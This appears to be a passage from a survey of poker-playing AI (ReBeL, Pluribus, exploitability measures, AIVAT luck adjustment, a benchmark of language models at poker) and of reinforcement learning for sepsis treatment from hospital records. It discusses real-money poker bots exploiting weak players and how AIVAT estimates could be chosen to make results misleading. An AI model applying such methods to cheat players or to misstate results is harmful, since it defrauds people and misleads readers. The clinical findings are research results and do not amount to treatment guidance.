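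ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built at Facebook, learns its values through self-play. They explain the method with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards but only a referee sees them. The players announce the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the actual card. Everyone can then update the probability of each card with Bayes' rule. Neither player has private information, so the state of the game consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. ReBeL searches from such a state, uses the result to train its value network, moves on to a later state and repeats.

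ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 units per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Kim had done best of the four players who faced Libratus, losing by 29 units per hand with a standard deviation of 78. These figures are too noisy to show which program was stronger.

### Which of these systems use reinforcement learning?

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play based on regret traditionally didn't use reinforcement learning, although people often apply that term to all of these programs because they improve through self-play. A reinforcement learner tries an action and sees what follows. CFR also computes what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has the rules and both players' strategies. A doctor can't calculate how the same patient would have responded to another drug, so Cepheus is a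 poor guide to what can be learned from patients, however well it plays.

| System | Prepared before play | Computed during play | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Complete strategy | Nothing | No |
| DeepStack | Value networks, from solved examples | New strategy at every decision | No, supervised learning |
| Libratus | Strategy for a simplified game | Detailed strategy late in the hand | No |
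| Pluribus | Strategy for a simplified game | Search, mostly after the first round | No |
| ReBeL | Value and policy networks, from self-play | Search | Yes, combined with search |

Some methods fall in between. For instance, Farina and Sandholm's algorithm for unknown games minimizes regret but receives only the payoffs of its own actions.

### Testing generic methods against specialised ones

Standard reinforcement learning methods long had a poor reputation in games with hidden information. *Policy gradient* methods, a form of policy search, tend to cycle in self-play, as best replies do. Researchers therefore built specialised algorithms on methods proven to converge. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether these algorithms were necessary. Their paper, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR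 in 2026.

They suspected that it wasn't because of an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, which had done well in earlier tests. At each step it chooses the new policy π that maximises

average action value − α × (distance of π from a fixed policy) − (1/η) × (distance of π from the current policy)

The fixed policy is often the one that picks every action with equal probability, so the α term keeps the player from becoming predictable. The last term prevents abrupt changes to the policy. Popular general-purpose methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) also reward randomness and limit how much the policy changes at each step. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that, with suitable settings, these methods should do as well as the specialised algorithms or better.

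None of their five test games is poker. One is liar's dice, a bluffing game, with two five-sided dice for each player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. All four are played on three-by-three boards, and players can't see each other's moves. Each of the five games has millions of information sets but is small enough that it's possible to compute exactly how much a policy would lose to the opponent that best exploits it.

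The study compared three generic methods (magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a relative called PPG) with four specialised ones:

- NFSP, which learns best replies to the average of past strategies
- PSRO, which learns best replies to an equilibrium among past strategies
- ESCHER, which is a neural-network version of CFR
- R-NaD, which uses a penalty on the policy to make self-play converge

The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for every pairing of game and algorithm, three times each, for 5,250 tuning runs. They then ran each pairing's best five combinations ten more times each, which added 1,750 evaluation runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

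No specialised algorithm outperformed the generic methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them or came close in a few cases. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The ranking was much the same when the trained policies played each other directly.

The results also suggest why earlier studies found generic methods weak. The *entropy coefficient* sets how strongly the learner is rewarded for keeping its choices random. On average, the best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but common software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults come from single-agent problems, where a learner can usually stop randomising once it has found the best action.

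Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble one another, and the study included only one version of each specialised approach, although dozens exist. Longer training might also change the ranking. The generic methods also started from an entropy coefficient that had already worked well in such games, while most other settings, including those of the rival algorithms, started from the defaults of existing software.

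The result doesn't show that policy gradients beat CFR itself. When the researchers ran table-based CFR variants on the four board games, the best came within about 0.001 of equilibrium. In a check on two of these games, magnetic mirror descent ended about 0.14 and 0.20 away. The comparison is therefore relevant mainly when a game is too large for tables or the learner can't compute what untried actions would have earned.

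*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method can approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The equilibrium belongs to a slightly altered game that includes a penalty on the policy, and the proof covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

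Fan and Farina (2026) then improved PPO itself in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. PPO judges an action partly by what happened later in the game, and in an equilibrium later choices stay random. Suppose one player picks heads or tails, and the other tries to pick the opposite without seeing the choice. If the second player picks each side half the time, both of the first player's choices are worth zero on average. But every round ends in a win or a loss, so the estimate is noisy even when the learner's values are exact. Fan and Farina replace the value of the choice made with an average over all possible choices. In three mid-sized games, this brought policies at least 15 percent closer to equilibrium than other policy gradient methods did.

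Fan and Farina also trained a policy for two-player no-limit hold'em in about 63 hours on four graphics cards. Without search during play, it beat Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 33 ± 19 units per hand over a million hands. They don't consider this a decisive win.

### What changes with more than two players

The argument that average strategies approach an equilibrium fails with three players, because one player's loss no longer equals a particular opponent's gain. CFR may therefore not converge to an equilibrium. No efficient general method is known for finding one, and Brown and Sandholm question whether a player should want to play one.

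Their example is a game in which players choose points on a ring and try to stay as far from one another as possible. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium. One player might compute the equilibrium at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and go to 0, while another computes the one at 10, 130 and 250 degrees and goes to 10. Each follows an equilibrium strategy, but they end up only 10 degrees apart. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy also no longer protects its user from losing.

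CFR keeps two weaker guarantees in games of any size. Its average regret still tends to zero, so its average result over training approaches what the best single strategy would have achieved against the same opponents. It also learns to avoid any action that is always worse than some alternative, and then any action that becomes always worse once those are removed. Neither guarantee covers how the finished strategy will perform against new opponents.

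The evidence for multiplayer programs therefore comes from matches, including those played by Pluribus and by Fan and Farina's program for Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Across 100,000 deals, each played with the sides swapped, Fan and Farina's program beat the previous best, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.152 points, with a standard error of 0.004.

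## Measuring how far a poker strategy can be beaten

A match measures how well a program did against the opponents it faced, but an opponent who knew its whole strategy might do much better. *Exploitability* is the amount a strategy loses on average, compared with equilibrium play, to a *best response*, which is the opposing strategy that does best against it.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors picks rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of games and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. No mix of the three gains more than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

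The opponent who always plays paper wins this match but is much easier to beat, because someone who always plays scissors would win every game against them. Their exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player they defeat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit one opponent's quirks but remain vulnerable to others.

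### Computing an exact best response

In Kuhn poker, suppose the second player never bluffs with a jack but otherwise follows the equilibrium. After a check, this player bets only with a king. After a bet, they always call with a king and call with a queen a third of the time. The first player can find the best reply for each card by averaging over the two cards the second player might hold.

| First player's card | Value of checking | Value of betting | Best choice |
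|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Queen | 0 | −1/2 | Check, then fold to a bet |
| King | 1 | 7/6 | Bet |

The first player's best choices win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a second player who never bluffs. The first player would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent, so never bluffing costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand. A first player who always opened with a check would only break even, and so would exploit only half of this weakness.

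The same calculation works in larger games, starting at the end of the hand and working backwards, as dynamic programming does. One pass is enough because the opponent's strategy is fixed, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out, whereas computing an equilibrium takes many iterations. In poker the players swap seats after each hand, so a strategy's exploitability is the average of what a best response wins from the two seats.

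A single pass through two-player limit hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, would still take ten years on a computer that examined three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made the calculation practical by walking through only the public events, which are the bets and the shared cards. At each point the method handles all 1,326 possible private hands together, so it looks up the opponent's probabilities once instead of 1,326 times. It also sorts the hands by strength, which makes comparing them at the end of a deal about eight times faster.

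They used the method on more than three dozen strategies, which took ten years of processor time in total. Until then, nobody had measured the worst-case performance of a serious competition program. They found that programs with a better worst case did not always do better in tournaments.

Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024). Bowling and colleagues had set a threshold of one thousandth by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Over those hands, a perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. Cepheus would therefore finish ahead about 6 percent of the time.

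No such figure exists for full no-limit hold'em. A computer that could do the calculation for the smaller game in ten years would need about 10¹⁴³ years for this one. Researchers who want exact values have to use smaller games. Fan and Farina computed exploitability in games with up to 52 million information sets.

### Strong programs that a simple method could beat

Even an imperfect opponent can show that a strategy is exploitable. If any legal strategy wins an average of 500 units (thousandths of a big blind) per hand against it, its exploitability is at least 500. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) used this fact to test leading no-limit programs with a method called local best response.

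The method needs access to the tested program's strategy, which specifies how often the program takes each action with each hand. It starts by treating every possible opposing hand as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities each time the program acts. It picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand.

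Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the method considers betting 100. The program would fold 60 percent of its likely hands, and the method would win 30 percent of the time when called. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 56 chips. If checking to the end would win the pot 45 percent of the time, it is worth 45 chips, so the method bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. Slumbot had lost to the winner by only 12 units per hand. Local best response beat Slumbot by about 4,000 units per hand and Act1 by about 3,300, even though Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. All four programs would have done better against their worst opponent by folding every hand, which loses 750 units per hand.

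Most of the weakness came from these programs grouping similar hands and playing them identically. Local best response used the exact cards in its hand, and it won thousands of units even when limited to bet sizes that the programs had prepared for. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. It lost about 2,400 units per hand once local best response could choose among 56 actions in the last two rounds.

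A program can be beatable even if local best response loses to it. Against the same program, local best response lost 536 units per hand when it used only the bet sizes covered by the program's strategy, but an exact calculation with those bet sizes showed that a perfect opponent would win 90 units per hand. DeepStack also beat local best response, by more than 350 units per hand. That is a better result than the older programs achieved, but it does not show the most that a cleverer opponent could win.

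### Learning to beat a fixed strategy

Local best response chooses actions using a rule specific to poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced this rule with reinforcement learning. Their program learns by playing against the fixed strategy, which it can treat as part of the environment, and it searches ahead before each move.

One test used a standard reinforcement learning agent trained to play Leduc hold'em. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game against this agent, while the learned opponent won about 2.23. An exact best response would have won 2.39, so the match against the near-equilibrium strategy revealed less than a third of the agent's weakness. The agent could be beaten by slightly more than a player who acts at random.

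Learned opponents also miss weaknesses. Against a Texas hold'em player who always calls, the learned opponent found 69 percent of the possible winnings, while local best response found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the learned opponent found 99 percent and local best response found 65 percent. In chess, the learned opponent could beat an early version of an agent but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. Its failure doesn't show that other opponents would fail too.

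The learned version was also much slower than the exact calculation, taking 150 seconds in Leduc hold'em instead of 30 millionths of a second. It is useful only where the exact calculation is impossible.

Exploitability also has a limitation, which Timbers and colleagues illustrate with chess. A strong player who always loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a player who resigns at once, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a strategy that beats the player.

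### Taking luck out of match results

Matches remain the usual test for no-limit programs, but they need many hands because luck strongly affects the results. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which the result of a single no-limit hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, players would need about 270,000 hands for a sizable advantage of 0.05 big blinds per hand to be twice the standard error. Claudico played 80,000 hands in its seven-day match against four professionals, and although it lost clearly, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

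AIVAT is a statistical method that removes much of this luck. It starts with a rough estimate of what each situation is worth. Suppose that, before the last card, the estimate is 10 chips for the player if a heart falls and −2 otherwise. A heart falls a quarter of the time, so the average is 1. If a heart falls, the player was lucky by 9 chips, and AIVAT subtracts 9 from the result. If another suit falls, AIVAT adds 3. The adjustments average zero (¼ × −9 + ¾ × 3), so they can't favour either player in the long run. This holds even if the estimates are poor, though better estimates remove more luck.

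When the researchers know a program's strategy, AIVAT makes the same adjustment for the program's random choices. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT also averages the results over every hand the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each one that way. In the no-limit simulations, this cut the standard deviation by more than two-thirds, so about 26,000 hands are enough instead of 270,000.

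The win reported for Pluribus against groups of five professionals is an AIVAT-adjusted figure. Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus finished the experiment behind in actual chips. They consider the adjusted result correct, but show how the method could give misleading results if used carelessly or dishonestly.

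The adjustments are guaranteed to average zero only if researchers fix the value estimates before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment, choosing estimates that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 units per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing the estimates differently, they could make Pluribus look certain to win or certain to lose.

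### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools, released a public test in March 2026 that lets researchers play their programs against the company's own agent in two-player no-limit hold'em, with scores adjusted using AIVAT. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands, over 150,000 hands played in 2022. That equals 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand, nearly four times the win rate the paper gives as typical for a strong professional.

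They also describe the agent's exploitability as close to zero, but the match can't establish that. Local best response had won about twenty times as much per hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot as the agent did, so a strategy can beat Slumbot comfortably and still have exploitability far from zero.

Provost and colleagues had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each without poker software. The table gives some of their results in big blinds per 100 hands, along with those of two simple strategies for comparison.

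| Player | Actual result | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 |
| Always bet everything | −332.4 | −380.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips, but only through luck, according to the adjusted results. Models took less than three years to progress this far from GPT-4, which did worse than folding every hand. These scores date from March 2026 and don't cover later models.

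Some of the remaining losses came from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 mistook the suits of about 2 percent of its hands, for example treating a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades as cards of the same suit. The models also varied their play too little. When GPT-5.3 reraised before the first shared cards were dealt, it nearly always held one of the best hands, so an observant opponent could fold.

The benchmark barely penalises that second fault, because the GTO Wizard agent doesn't adapt to its opponent. Provost and colleagues say that their test measures only mistakes that lose chips against a fixed near-equilibrium strategy. They expect that the language models would lose more to an opponent who studied them.

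### Safe play and exploiting mistakes

Equilibrium play wins nothing on average against the player who picks rock 40 percent of the time. Always choosing paper wins an average of 0.1 points per game, but it risks losing every game if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A compromise is to choose paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. This wins an average of 0.067 points per game, two-thirds as much as always choosing paper, and no opponent can win more than a third of a point per game from it on average, compared with a full point from a player who always chooses paper.

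One way to find such compromises, called a restricted Nash response, is to assume that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as harmfully as possible. The program then maximises

p × gain against the prediction − (1 − p) × exploitability

Equilibrium play never scores below zero here, so the chosen strategy can't either, and its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its gain. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent's weakness is small compared with the risk, so leaving the equilibrium is worthwhile only if p is above five-sixths.

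At p = 0.5, exploitability can equal the gain. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a related method on Leduc hold'em and found that exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, though it could exceed the gain against opponents who were already close to optimal.

These methods need a prediction of the opponent's strategy. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to form this prediction from experience. AlphaExploitem reads a record of every earlier hand against the current opponent. One neural network summarises each hand, and another combines the summaries. They trained it against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of older versions, and simple players with obvious faults, such as nearly always raising or nearly always folding.

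In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the faulty players it had trained against, roughly twice as much as a similar program trained only through self-play. It won slightly more, 1.16, from 12 faulty players it had not faced before. Hiding the earlier hands from the same trained program cut its winnings to 0.54 against the familiar players and 0.52 against the new ones, so about half of its winnings came from remembering how the opponent had played. In Kuhn poker, hiding the earlier hands cut its winnings against familiar opponents from 0.38 to 0.09.

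To check that this didn't make the program weak, Murgoci and colleagues had it play against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. But a fixed equilibrium player doesn't adapt to exploit predictable play. An exact best response, which is easy to compute in both games, would be a stricter test. The faulty players didn't learn either, though one switched between two styles every 50 hands. A cunning opponent could play badly for a while to mislead the program, then exploit the resulting mistakes.

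### Bots and live assistance in real-money games

Lisý and Bowling mentioned in 2016 that they knew of programs playing for real money online. In 2024, Kit Chellel reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* on a large poker bot operation that began in the Siberian city of Omsk. Players can also cheat through live assistance, in which they play the hand themselves but follow a program's advice. Consulting the same program after the game is a legitimate way to study.

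A bot's winnings come from the other players, and weak players are likely to lose the most. In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won the most from the most reckless opponents and little from very cautious ones. Murgoci and colleagues hope their work will help people find weaknesses in their own play and in their opponents'. Finding opponents' weaknesses would help a bot as well as an honest student.

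The victims can rarely tell from their results. Suppose a player loses 5 big blinds per 100 hands to a bot. After 10,000 hands the expected loss is 500 big blinds, but luck can shift the result by about 1,300 in either direction, based on the standard deviation from the AIVAT simulations. The player would still be ahead about 35 percent of the time, and could lose just as much to many honest opponents. The site's operator can tell more easily because it has a record of every player's cards and decisions.

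Poker sites generally ban bots and live assistance. Operators can close an account they catch breaking these rules, confiscate its balance and compensate the players who lost to it. A ban on live assistance is hard to enforce from the hands played alone, since a person who has studied an equilibrium strategy thoroughly may make the same decisions as someone reading them off a screen.

Researchers can also limit what they release. Brown and Sandholm described the main algorithms in Pluribus but withheld the code, because people play poker commercially and they judged that the risks of release outweighed the benefits. Withholding the code makes the program harder to copy, but it offers less protection now that strong play takes fewer resources to produce. Code related to Slumbot is publicly available, and Fan and Farina's program, which came out ahead of Slumbot, needed only modest hardware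 to train.

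## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Researchers who learn a treatment policy from hospital records have to infer each treatment's effects from the patients who received it, because they can't treat those patients again with a different drug. A poker program, by contrast, can test a bet by dealing more hands.

The usual medical name for such a policy is a *dynamic treatment regime*. It is a set of rules, one for each decision point, for choosing the next treatment based on the patient's history, including earlier treatments and responses. "Give drug A, then give B if A fails" is a simple example. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Prediction* that the reward can combine early signs of improvement with final outcomes such as survival.

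### From patient records to action values

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Doctors make these decisions every few hours, and intensive care units record a lot of data about each patient, so sepsis has become a common test case for learning treatment policies from records.

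Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the best-known system of this kind, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They selected 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and trained the system on 80 percent of them. They left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer choosing doses to keep the patient alive.

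To turn measurements into states, the researchers summarised 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups, and each group became a state. The number is a compromise, because fewer states would group together patients who need different treatment, while more would leave too few examples in each state.

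They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to the top quarter of the doses that doctors gave, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99.

They then counted how often each action led from one state to another and treated the frequencies as the dynamics. They computed the action values with *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy, works out the value of every action under that policy, switches to the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Q-learning could have used the same records without counting transitions.

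The training data has about 13,700 admissions with about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 recorded decisions. There are 18,750 state-action pairs, so the average pair has about ten examples. Many pairs have far fewer because doctors tend to choose similar doses for similar patients.

### Why rare treatments look too good

Suppose the records for one state contain 150 patients, of whom 147 received the usual dose and three received an unusual one. Of the 147, 60 percent survived, and all three of the others did. If the unusual dose saves only half of such patients, all three will survive by luck one time in eight. If the state has eight unusual doses, each given to three patients and each saving half of such patients, at least one dose will have a perfect record about two-thirds of the time.

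A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state will often pick a dose that did well only by chance. It then overestimates the value of that state and, working backwards, of any earlier state that leads to it. If a dose never appears in the records for a state, a neural network still estimates its value there by extrapolating from other doses and states.

*Pessimistic* methods deliberately lower the values of actions for which the records provide little evidence. The best-known is conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary Q-learning fits its values to targets computed from the records. The conservative version minimises

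½ × average squared error + α × (average value of the actions under consideration − average value of the actions in the records)

The α term lowers the values of actions that the learner is considering but doctors rarely took. In a simple version that stores values in a table and considers the usual and unusual doses equally often, each dose's value falls by α × (½ ÷ its share of the records − 1). The usual dose accounts for 98 percent of the records and the unusual one for 2 percent. If the reward for survival is 1 and α is 0.02, the value of the usual dose rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and that of the unusual dose drops from 1 to 0.52, so the learner now chooses the usual dose.

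With α at 0.01, the unusual dose would keep a value of 0.76 and still rank highest. The designer has to choose α but cannot test the result on patients. The penalty also depends on how often doctors gave a dose, not how well it works, so it lowers the value of a rare treatment even when that treatment really is better. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Perera and colleagues also mention, considers only actions similar to those in the records. As a simpler safeguard, Komorowski and colleagues discarded any transition that appeared fewer than five times.

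### When sicker patients receive more of a drug

Pessimism doesn't help when a common treatment looks worse than it is. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. A drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill, so patients who take it can still die more often than patients who don't.

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
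|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No drug | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All | No drug | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| All | Drug | 500 | 165 | 33% |

Overall, patients who received the drug died nearly twice as often as those who did not. This is *confounding*, because severity affected both who got the drug and who died. If the records include severity, a learner can compare patients who were equally ill and find that treating everyone would lead to 225 deaths and treating no one to 300. If the records omit severity, the learner has only the last two rows to use and recommends never giving the drug, which would raise deaths from 255 to 300. Ten times as many records would not correct this error, because the percentages would be the same.

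The same pattern appears in real hospitals. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, studied patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. All were receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Among those whose doctors soon added a second vasopressor, vasopressin, 53.8 percent died in hospital, compared with 38.1 percent of those on norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin group was already much sicker. At the start, its median vasopressor dose was 0.38 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, compared with 0.15 in the other group. When the researchers adjusted for 24 recorded characteristics, the estimated difference in deaths was 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

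### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their system, the AI Clinician. They chose the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit in the remaining Boston patients, then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated these values with weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors' decisions happened to match the policy.

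The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 means that about 8 percent of patients or fewer would die, while 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital. The policy recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while the doctors gave them 17 percent of the time. It also recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave.

Patients also died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. This finding may be confounded, because a patient who received far more drug than the policy recommended may have been sicker in ways that the 750 states don't capture. Wighton's announcement for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, nevertheless described the system's decisions as more reliable than those of human doctors, although the paper itself called for clinical trials.

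In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed from the original figures that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this odd result to the scoring method, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently. Deaths among the sickest can therefore count against the doctors but barely against the policy.

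Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its estimated value was well above the doctors', but they showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another of their concerns, that such a policy can recommend a rare treatment with a high but noisy estimated value over the usual treatments for the sickest patients, which have consistently low values.

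In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their critics had tested a different model on different patients, and that a single patient proves little. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready to recommend doses directly. They said the never-treat policy scored well because it could be evaluated only on patients who had received no drug, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician had not benefited in this way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

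Their objection to the rebuilt model is fair, but their explanation of the never-treat score is less reassuring, because they concede that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors by judging it on healthier patients. The AI Clinician differs from the never-treat policy in recommending more vasopressor, but that doesn't show that its score is free of the same bias.

On rare treatments, the reply reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it at most 5 percent of the time. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated the doctors' policy in their model and got a death rate of 22.47 percent, almost exactly the recorded 22.5 percent. This is good evidence that the model describes what happened under the doctors' usual choices, but it doesn't test predictions about doses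 they seldom gave.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but no trial has established the best time to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a 2025 *JAMA* study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to look for a rule. The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals in three outside datasets.

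The problem is simpler than the AI Clinician's. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule determines only whether to start vasopressin, not the dose. The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In the outside datasets, the rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than received it, and at an earlier stage of illness.

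| Starting vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared hours in which the doctors' action matched the rule with hours in which it didn't. After adjustment, the odds of death in hospital were lower when they matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). Very roughly, that is 35 deaths instead of 40 per hundred patients. The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower (odds ratio 0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

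The adjustment gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition, so that the groups became comparable. This can't correct for anything missing from the records, so the researchers also calculated an *E-value*. It measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

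If the risk ratio is below 1, we use its reciprocal as R. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio fairly well. Here √0.81 is 0.9, so R is 1/0.9 = 1.11 and E is 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues report. An unrecorded factor linked to a 46 percent difference in both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death would be enough to explain the result. For the upper end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives only 1.27. By comparison, severe illness in the invented example above made treatment four times as likely and death without the drug five times as likely.

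Another check added information about the hospitals and their intensive care units. In the largest outside dataset, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers call this consistent with the main result, although the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

They also ran two falsification tests, which check for effects that should not exist. One tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. The other replaced the rule with starting vasopressin two hours after onset for everyone. Neither showed a statistically significant association. The odd-hour result is weak evidence against confounding. Even a badly confounded study could pass that test, because severity affects whether patients die but hardly affects whether they die in an odd-numbered hour.

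The main result was sensitive to modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

### What else could explain fewer deaths

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the OVISS data did not include whether patients received the right antibiotics promptly or whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. Both affect survival, and a team that gives antibiotics quickly may also give vasopressin quickly. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves mention that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

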